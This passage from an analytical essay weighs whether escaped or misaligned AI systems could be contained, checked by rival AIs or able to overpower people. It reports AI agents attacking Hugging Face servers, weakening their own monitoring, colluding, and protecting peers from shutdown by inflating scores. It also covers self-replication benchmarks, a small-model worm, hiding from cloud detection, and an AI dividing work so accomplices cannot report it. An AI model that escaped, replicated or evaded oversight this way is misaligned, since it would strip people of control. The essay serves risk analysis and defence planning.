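Encouragingly, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The agents' behaviour therefore depended heavily on conditions that developers control. But a reduction of that size could still leave many incidents if people ran the models a thousand times as often.

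Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. He quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." This is evidence against the simplest version of Carlsmith's third reason, that competition makes any pause impossible. But two weeks is very short, and one of the agents that weakened its monitoring in October was running on GPT-6 Astra.

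OpenAI's public statements also fit that third reason. In September it said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company that thinks this can slow down alone and risk falling behind, or keep going and hope everyone slows down together.

The new monitoring will be less useful if models' visible reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what they do. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

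People also get used to warnings, a problem that isn't among Carlsmith's three. Mowshowitz wrote about an earlier disclosure that "We have become numb to all this". He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned, and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of using them. A long series of small, harmless failures could make the next one less alarming, even if it was more serious.

### What governments have done

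Governments can change developers' incentives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to be more careful with tests, including tests of models they never release.

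The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares existing state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. That law didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

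Deadlines of this kind address a real weakness, since OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record for at least 29 days before it told Australia. But a deadline normally starts when a company learns of an incident, so it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

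Reporting rules can also miss models that aren't meant for release. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July attack, and The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover such a model.

Congress has passed none of the three main federal AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

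Australia has moved faster, announcing plans for an AI safety regulator two months after its government learned of the Medicare breach. The regulator could fine companies for breaking mandatory standards, and companies would have to report misaligned behaviour quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

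This is a good example of the feedback Carlsmith hoped for, in which one incident leads to much wider changes. The incident was surprisingly small to have had that effect. But Australia has no leading AI developer of its own, so it can regulate such companies without giving up much, and its rules would apply only to those that want to operate there.

### Agreements between rivals

The number of actors is the hardest cause to address, because a careful company gains little safety if its competitors carry on as before. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. With such an alert, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents were attacking it, if OpenAI had known. But the Paris Call sets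 no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Later that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. It would therefore have to address warnings before going further, and so would its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the proposal suggests setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

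Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he shared Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also stay under the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI had traced some of the behaviour behind the July attack to that kind of training, so a limit that encouraged more of it could make similar failures more likely.

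## Whether AI systems that escape can be contained and removed

An agreement between developers can stop them from building a dangerous system, but it can't remove one that has already escaped. This limitation mattered little in 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of trying to stay on its servers. Premise 5 is about systems that do try to stay and that people fail to remove.

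### What an escape involves

People use the word "escape" for four different things. The first is leaving a restricted environment, as when an AI agent that writes software for a company gets around the restrictions on its sandbox and contacts an outside server. It still runs on the company's computers, so the company can end it by stopping a program. The second is surviving outside, which requires the agent to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine the company doesn't control and start running there. The third is growing, as when that copy earns or steals enough to run ten more. The fourth is resisting removal, as when the police seize the machines running those ten copies and the system carries on somewhere else.

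| Stage | What the system needs | What defenders hold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | A gap in the restrictions, and enough secrecy to use it before anyone looks | The machines it runs on, their network connections and their logs |
| Surviving | Its own weights, hardware with enough memory, and money or stolen access | Data centres, cloud accounts and payment systems |
| Growing | More hardware every month, and copies that can work unsupervised | Chip supply, banks and the ability to fix security flaws |
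| Resisting removal | Copies in many places, or people who protect it | Network operators, courts, armed forces and their own AI tools |

The Hugging Face agents took control of other people's servers, but the models kept running at OpenAI, which could stop them by ending the tests. Containment at this stage depends a lot on how soon somebody notices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another case, in which agents allowed to use the internet during a cybersecurity test acted against real people and organizations from 25 to 28 July 2026. The security team stopped every run about an hour after receiving an alert. The institute also had to work with GitHub, a code-sharing platform, to remove what one agent had left there, and by then later agents had already found and reused some of that agent's accounts.

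### Tests of replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 post for METR by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, covers the later stages. They imagined AI agents that pay for their own computing power and multiply outside anyone's control, and they found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. This was a judgement about systems nobody had built, but researchers have since tested some of the skills those systems would need.

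The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Some tests require a model to pass financial companies' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. The five best models were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping access, so identity checks may be one of the weaker barriers.

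The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests took place in simplified settings. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without being noticed. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

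Having to complete every step greatly lowers a system's chance of replicating on any one attempt. If replication takes four steps and a system has a 60% chance at each, it completes all four about 13% of the time. With 20 attempts and no risk of being shut down, it would still have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failed attempt carries a 50% chance that someone notices and shuts the system down for good, its overall chance falls to about 23%, even with unlimited attempts. Making each step harder helps much less. If the chance at each step fell from 60% to 50%, a system with 20 attempts and no risk of shutdown would still have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

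*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could both break into vulnerable computers and start a working copy of a model there. The success rate rose very quickly, from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.6 was copying Qwen, a model anyone can download. To copy itself, it would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic. Real targets may also be better defended than the computers in the test.

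*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower test, of whether a model can write the code it would need to replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that the researchers ran in compressed form on their own computers succeeded. The ability therefore isn't confined to the largest models, though models that run easily on a home computer didn't yet have it.

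### Small models on cheap machines

The most capable models are easier to contain because they are so large. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and that models this large have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Small open-weight models have no central off switch, because anyone can download them and no company controls where they run.

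To test how little hardware such a model needs, Anthropic researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A model this size can therefore run on about $825 worth of hardware, but at that speed it would produce fewer than 34,000 tokens a day, and a million-token job would take about a month.

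In a second experiment, the researchers placed an AI "worm", a program that copies itself between computers, on one of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed all the steps, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. When they left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Based on how fast small models had been improving, Anthropic expected one to match GLM-5.2 before 2027.

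Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The missing passwords matter more for containment than the instructions do, because containment depends on what a system can do if it tries. Anthropic accepts that the missing passwords make its results an upper bound, and its researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

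They expect a worm that runs on small models to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to eradicate. If the number doubled every three days, defenders would have to clean more than a fifth of all infected devices every day to make the number fall. If they cleaned 30% a day, it would take about three months to get from 100,000 infected devices down to one. If they stopped after cleaning 99.9% of them, the remaining 100 could become 100,000 again in 30 days.

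### Cutting off the chips

Aschenbrenner thinks people's greatest advantage over a rogue AI is in computing power. Whoever has the most will be more powerful, and people can control it by "traditional, physical means". If a misaligned system started wreaking havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. To take over the world, the system would need most of the world's computing power, or at least a large share, and he sees no reason why people would let it have that much.

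AI systems' need for chips does give people several advantages. A program can copy itself in minutes, but it can't copy the processor it runs on. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre and its electricity supply are easy to notice. People also own all of this equipment at the start.

Carlsmith agreed that tracking computing power helps, but replied that training a model takes the most computing power. Once trained, a misaligned system could be a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips.

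By a rough calculation, the hardware used to train a large model could run thousands of copies of it. A common approximation is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Hardware that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could therefore process about 45 trillion tokens in the next three months. One copy running continuously at 100 tokens a second would process about 0.8 billion tokens in that time, so the hardware could run about 57,000 copies. Models in ordinary use are less efficient than this, but even if the real figure were a tenth as high, 1% of the hardware could run more than 50 copies.

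Size still limits where those copies could run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. That is more than the combined memory of a thousand of Anthropic's TV boxes, which would also have to exchange data constantly, so most household devices are ruled out. But a few dozen data-centre chips could hold the model easily, and a customer renting that many, out of the millions in use, wouldn't look unusual.

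Aschenbrenner's argument works much better for limiting an escaped system's growth than for preventing its survival. Destroying 99% of the world's chips might still leave the system enough to keep running, and people would lose nearly all of their own computing power. But stopping new chips from reaching the system would make it very hard for it to train a stronger successor or run millions of copies.

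Carlsmith thinks even this limit could weaken, because a rogue system might improve its software to get more out of the chips it had. If it doubled its efficiency every year, 1,000 chips would do the work of 8,000 after three years. He adds that people's own chips are less useful to them if they can't build aligned systems that compete with the misaligned ones.

### Finding the system and agreeing to act

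A missile strike on escaped AI systems would require knowing where their hardware is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that the dangerous systems will run in a few identifiable data centres, or that they will fail to anticipate an obvious response such as an attack on their hardware. They might get computing power by buying it, by hacking, or by persuading or deceiving people into providing it.

In *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise run by the American policy research organization RAND, participants faced a version of this problem while playing senior officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with unknown motives. Establishing who was responsible emerged as one of officials' main needs for shaping an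 international response. During that first week, a government might well blame a rival country, which would make it harder to get that country's help.

It could be just as hard to identify which of a cloud provider's customers are fronts for a rogue AI. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are fronts, and its detection software catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 95 fronts and about 10,000 legitimate customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to the AI. Closing every flagged account would interrupt thousands of businesses, possibly including hospitals and banks, and would still miss five fronts. Checking each account by hand would avoid this disruption but give the AI time to move.

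An escaped AI system is harder to remove if it is running in another country. A government can order a data centre on its own territory to shut down, but it has to ask another government to shut down one abroad. That government might not believe the evidence, or it might be using the system itself. Destroying the data centre instead could start a war. Carlsmith warns that companies and states could protect worrying AI projects, and that there might be too many of these projects to interfere with all of them.

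The people who control the chips would also have to be confident enough to act, and willing to accept the political and military consequences. Aschenbrenner thinks a frightened society would be willing. In a "rogue replication" variation on *AI 2027*, self-replicating AI systems spread from the middle of 2026, and the constant crises they cause make governments willing to cooperate. Repeated attacks would plausibly have this effect, but a system that stayed quiet wouldn't provoke governments to act, and it would be harder to remove by the time it became a visible threat.

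### RAND's three last resorts

Carlsmith described a failed AI takeover that people stopped by turning off the entire internet. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, examined whether people could do this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

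The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion's pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the strength of the pulse to about a tenth, and large data centres might be well shielded. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI, leaving people without electricity or telephones while the AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

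A global internet shutdown would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts that it would be complete. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and many private links. Shutting down the routing system would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down, since nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are American, but it exists mainly for people's convenience and a capable AI might not need it.

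Shutting down the internet would disrupt everything that relies on it, including finance, public safety, traffic control and factories. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organize this without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with specialized AI tools. What he calls "digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would track down copies and delete them. These tools would do much less damage to society than the other two measures, and he thinks they are more likely to work. But nobody has built them. A hunter would need enough independence to beat an unconstrained opponent, and that might put it beyond human control. The hunter's main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had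 to find hardware wherever it could.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try hard to prevent one. His results are discouraging for the last stage of an escape but have little bearing on the earlier stages. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks these would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets.

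### When removal becomes impossible

Removing an escaped AI system becomes much more disruptive the longer the escape continues. If an agent has only left its sandbox, its developer has to interrupt a test and the security staff have some extra work. Providers can still remove a few copies on rented servers if they can find them and close the accounts, though they will probably cut off some innocent customers too. Once copies are multiplying on thousands of devices, owners may have to replace or disconnect machines they use every day. Stopping a large population established in many countries could require rationing chips or shutting down data centres that whole economies depend on.

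Even then, people couldn't be certain they had removed every copy. A copy of the weights on an unplugged disk uses no electricity and sends no messages, so searching the internet wouldn't reveal it. However, it can't do anything until a person or another AI system starts it again.

Some developments could leave people unable or unwilling to remove an escaped AI. First, the AI might be able to power and repair its own hardware, which Vermeer suggests an existentially threatening system could do. As long as it needs human technicians and human power stations, people have some way to cut off its power and maintenance. Second, a state with nuclear weapons might want to keep the system running and protect it. Third, the system might occupy machines that supply food, water or medical care and that people can't replace in time. The replication tests so far give little evidence about these conditions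 because they measure how well models get onto computers, not what happens in the physical world afterwards.

Failing to remove every copy wouldn't make premise 5 true, though. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, but it didn't disempower anyone. A small model running on TV boxes could become the same kind of chronic nuisance. If it couldn't get the chips to train a better version of itself, it would fall further behind the defenders' systems every year. A copy of a frontier model would be much more dangerous, especially if people couldn't trust the only systems able to hunt it either.

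## Whether AI systems would hold each other in check

Other AI systems may help people hunt down dangerous ones. The world will probably contain many AI systems with different goals, and some may be aligned. If one started to grab power, the others could tell people what it was doing, offer its customers and suppliers better terms, or defend the computers it was trying to take over. If these checks worked reliably, premise 5 would be false even in a world with many misaligned systems. This is the idea behind Aschenbrenner's comparison of misaligned AI with China and Amazon.

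### Misalignment, deception and cooperation

Suppose three rival delivery companies each put an AI system in charge of their business. Three things could stop these systems from keeping each other in check:

- Shared misalignment: each system wants to enlarge its own fleet of vehicles as much as possible, and none of them cares what happens to people.
- Shared deception: all three hide this from their owners and behave well whenever they think someone is watching.
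- Cooperation: the systems help each other, for instance by agreeing that none will report the others.

The systems could be openly misaligned if their owners tolerated it for profit. They could also all be deceptive without communicating with each other, like students who each decide to cheat in the same exam.

Aschenbrenner thinks that, unless one system suddenly leaps ahead, people would lose only if all three things happened. He considers it fairly central whether AI systems will be "misaligned in a very correlated way and deceive us collaboratively", and he doubts they will, because any one of them could expose the others. If 100 systems each had an independent 5% chance of revealing the deception, the chance that none did would be only about 0.6%.

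Carlsmith thinks shared misalignment could be enough, since every developer might lack a workable alignment method. Suppose ten developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned system. All ten will do so about one time in a thousand if their chances are independent, but half the time if the result depends entirely on whether the field has found a working method.

He also expects a lot of deception in such a world. But each system would have its own reason to deceive people, so his argument doesn't depend on the systems cooperating.

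Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree less about how AI systems would treat each other than about what people could do with the resulting opportunities. Aschenbrenner thinks every betrayal gives people another chance to correct the problem, while Carlsmith thinks a betrayal helps only if people still have the means to act on it. Carlsmith's argument for disempowerment doesn't rest on shared misalignment alone. He also assumes that the misaligned systems become much more capable than people and the tools people can control. Until that happened, people might survive among misaligned rivals, and even benefit from their rivalry.

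### When rivalry helps people

Rivalry between AI systems helps people when the rivals need something from them.

| | People have something the systems need | People have nothing the systems need |
|---|---|---|
| The systems compete | Rivals bid for people's help | People are bystanders |
| The systems cooperate | People can bargain, but only with one buyer | People get whatever the systems leave them |

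The systems compete just as hard in both cells of the top row. Suppose two misaligned systems want control of a country's electricity supply. One has a strength of 45, the other has 40 and people have 10. The weaker system can win with people's help, since their combined strength would be 50, so both systems have reason to offer people a good deal.

Now suppose both systems become ten times as strong and people don't. The systems have 450 and 400, so adding 10 to either side no longer changes the result. They are still rivals, but neither has any reason to consult people. Carlsmith's click-maximizers are in the same position. People could still decide the outcome if the two systems were within 10 points of each other, but they couldn't count on that lasting.

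The example generously treats people as a single group. In a real contest, some people would probably support each side, and their efforts would partly cancel out.

### How much aligned AI would be enough?

People would be much stronger in such a contest if they had aligned AI systems on their side. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI. Carlsmith's third premise is that aligned systems are much harder to build, which still allows for a mix of the two.

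A rough condition for the aligned systems to hold off the others is

*a* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of computing power that aligned systems run on, *e* is how much they get done per unit of computing power, relative to misaligned systems, and *d* is the amount of defensive work needed to stop one unit of attack. If the alignment tax halves the aligned systems' output and defence is as easy as attack, they need more than two-thirds of the computing power. If defence takes twice as much work as attack, they need over 80%, and if it takes half as much, they need just over 50%. Carlsmith finds it plausible that attackers will have the advantage in cybersecurity, which would raise the required share.

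People would also have to know which systems were aligned. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls one difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. Suppose people believe that aligned systems run on 80% of the computing power, but a quarter of those systems are only pretending to be aligned. Aligned systems then have 60% of the computing power, which is too little even if defence is as easy as attack, and people are already relying on the pretenders for defence.

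Cold Takes also describes a King Lear problem. It is hard to know how an AI will behave when it has power over you if you have only seen it without that power. A system might defend people faithfully while they could still replace it, and then change sides when other AI systems seemed likely to win.

### Why a fighting AI needs power

If there were too few aligned systems, people might try to set misaligned ones against each other. Aschenbrenner points out that the American military would have a very strong incentive to make sure its AI fought China's. But Carlsmith's objection still applies: an owner who wants to win has to make the system more powerful.

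Imagine a bank that uses a misaligned AI to defend its network against a rogue one. The rogue's attacks take only seconds, so the bank lets its defender act without waiting for approval. An attack could come from anywhere, so the defender needs access to the whole network. It also needs permission to rewrite software, so that it can fix security flaws as it finds them, and enough computing power to keep up with the attacker. By the time the defender can win, it controls much of what the rogue was trying to take. The bank then has to take those powers back from a system that has just beaten a very capable opponent.

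The defender might also prefer a deal. Suppose control of the network is worth 100 to each system, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from a fight, so both would do better to share the network and get 50 each. They would need some way to trust each other, which might be difficult, but they wouldn't need the same goals.

The military has a reason to control its AI well, but it also has a reason to give its AI more power whenever the enemy seems to be ahead, so its incentives don't remove this problem. Giving the AI a narrower job is safer. An AI that only tells people where to find a suspicious program needs much less power than one that has to defeat the program, and people can check its answer.

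### Paying an AI to inform

Carlsmith thinks people should try to give AI systems incentives to expose each other's deception, but expects this to be another temporary fix. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that authorities often reward citizens who report crimes. It also warns that AI monitors are vulnerable to the same risks as the systems they watch, and that a failure could do more damage if monitoring had made people more willing to rely on AI.

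An AI involved in a plot would do better to inform on it if

*v* × *R* > *s* × *G*

where *v* is the chance that people confirm its report and pay the reward *R*, and *s* is the chance that the plot succeeds and gives it a gain of *G*. With a 90% chance of a reward worth 20, informing is worth 18. If the plot has a 10% chance of bringing it 100, staying silent is worth 10, so the AI should inform. If the plot's chance rises to 30%, it should stay silent. The offer therefore works best while people are strong enough to defeat most plots anyway, which supports Carlsmith's view that it would be temporary.

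The AI would also have to value the reward and believe that people would keep their promise. If it thought its developer would retrain it as soon as it confessed, it might expect to gain nothing it cared about.

A safe way for an AI to inform on other AIs should protect it from retaliation and make false accusations useless. The simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) have some of these features. An agent can name another agent and give a reason, and a mechanism then checks the report and can ban the offender. The agents can see who has been banned but don't learn who reported whom. This secrecy would protect an informer less in a plot with only three members, since the other two could probably guess who made the report. Checking whether an agent broke a rule in a simulation is also much easier than checking whether an AI secretly wants power.

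Developers could also arrange the work so that no agent can cause harm alone. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) shows that if at least *k* + 1 agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, the arrangement protects against *k* colluding agents. With three agents responsible, for example, two colluding agents couldn't cause the harm if the third did its job. But not every decision can be divided this way, and shared misalignment could make all three go rogue.

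### Experiments on collusion and reporting

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would collude when they had the chance. The agents shared a task, such as arranging transfers of hospital patients, and were all meant to maximize the same score. They discussed their plans in several rounds before choosing what to do. In the main test, two agents also had a private channel, but nobody told them to use it against the others. The researchers looked for collusion in the agents' choices and in their messages.

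They describe a partly disloyal agent as maximizing

(1 − λ) × (the group's score) + λ × (the coalition's score)

Suppose one plan gives the group 10 points and the coalition 2, while another gives the group 7 and the coalition 8. An agent prefers the second plan if λ is above one third. Collusion is unprompted when the instructions set λ to zero but the agent behaves as if it were higher.

Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency towards unprompted collusion. But the paper's example of an unprompted private message is mild. An agent claims a task and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often didn't act on the plan. Judging by the messages alone would therefore overestimate the harm, while judging by the results alone could miss failed attempts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion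 Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests monitoring both messages and results with separate overseer agents that have no stake in the other agents' reward.

Agents may also help each other without wanting power for themselves. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, for example by inflating their scores. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists aiding other AIs among problematic power-seeking behaviours.

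The evidence on whether agents report a peer's misconduct is more encouraging, at least for some models. In a randomized experiment described in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Of those told to expect an auditor, 31% mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reporting varied far more by model. Claude Opus reported the peer 90% of the time without an auditor and 96.7% with one, and Claude Sonnet did so 86.7% of the time in both conditions. The other models did so between 0% and 20% of the time.

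These results give some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that different systems will fail in different ways. If three agents each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a cheat, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Adding a fourth with a 90% chance raises it to 93%. But the agents tested had to write a report anyway, so telling someone took almost no extra effort.

### Why nobody raised the alarm in July

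The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such report to write. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on their message board didn't join the attack, but most of those were probably running at other times rather than refusing. Greenblatt reports that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in, so fewer than 54 of them stayed out.

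The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting people. They found between three and six, none of which tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million. The agents' silence was clearly not independent, which isn't surprising, because most were copies of the same model. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

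Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but others persuaded it to do so. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Cooperation was unusually easy here because one agent's success did not harm the others. Systems that belonged to rival companies and competed for the same customers would have more reason to betray each other. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how rival systems would behave, but good evidence against relying on one copy of a model to report another, at least if nobody has given it a way to do so.

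The agents sometimes restrained each other. One found email credentials on a hacked machine and asked the other agents on the message board for permission to use them to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agent that issued the veto had also found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use, so it enforced a rule against deceiving a person by email while taking part in a much larger break-in.

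The investigation also depended on AI. Three people could not read all the long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though it was one of the models involved. They acknowledge that it would have been difficult to tell if it was misleading them. Another developer's model might be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system read its confidential data.

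## Whether AI systems could overpower people

Even if AI systems didn't restrain each other, a misaligned one would still have to gain power over eight billion people, who live in the physical world and start out owning nearly everything in it. An AI that controlled every bank account couldn't use them to get rice from a farmer who had stopped accepting money.

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could affect whether a misaligned system's attempt to gain power succeeds. Some, such as hacking and computing power, help the system mainly inside computers. Five extend beyond computers: automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology and the capacity for destruction. He included the list partly to show how hard it is to go from seeking power to keeping it.

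### Routes into the physical world

The most direct way for AI systems to overpower people would be to take control of machines that already run without human operators. In one RAND scenario, AI takes control of water and power supplies, robots, and drones. RAND also warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though existing safety practices might reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

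People can usually take back control of equipment by hand, which is the main obstacle to AI systems overpowering them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches themselves. Companies weaken this obstacle when they automate and remove the staff and the switches to save money.

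An AI without robots could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people into acting for it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky 2022) suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only an ordinary business. But some of those allies might report the AI. If it had 100 accomplices who knew what they were doing, and each had an independent 1% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that none did that year would be 37%. With 1,000 accomplices, it would be about 0.004%. The AI would do better to divide the work so that hardly anyone knew what it was for. Automation would help, because an AI could supervise thousands of small jobs at once, and using robots for some of them would mean fewer human witnesses.

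An AI might use political influence to get protection that it couldn't buy. Carlsmith mentions manipulating public debate, lobbying, and backing a particular candidate, company or dictator. But an AI that won over one ministry would still face the courts, the opposition and nearly 200 other governments, and its opponents would have AI to help them too. The AI would have fewer people to persuade if officials let AI draft their laws and filter their information.

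New technology could make up for a lack of allies, but someone has to build and test it. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. Suppose a weapon takes three years to design and seven to build and test. An AI that designs it 100 times faster would only shorten the total from ten years to about seven. Automated laboratories and factories could shorten the rest, but they are large and hard to hide.

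Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences or analysing intelligence could be enough for an AI to overpower people, even without exotic technology. An army that already had drones could install such software much faster than it could build a new weapon.

Finally, an AI could use or threaten mass destruction. A government that does this has to fear retaliation, but an AI might have no territory to strike, and Carlsmith notes that some weapons that kill people wouldn't affect it. The main obstacle is access, since governments guard these weapons very carefully. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people making those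 decisions, or it could gain control without permission. Governments can prevent the first by keeping AI out of launch decisions, but their officers could still act on false information.

### RAND's extinction study

RAND considered these nuclear routes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who also assessed the last-resort measures against rogue AI, wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

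They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

The nuclear war scenario didn't refute the hypothesis. The nine nuclear powers together have more than 12,000 warheads, but even if AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

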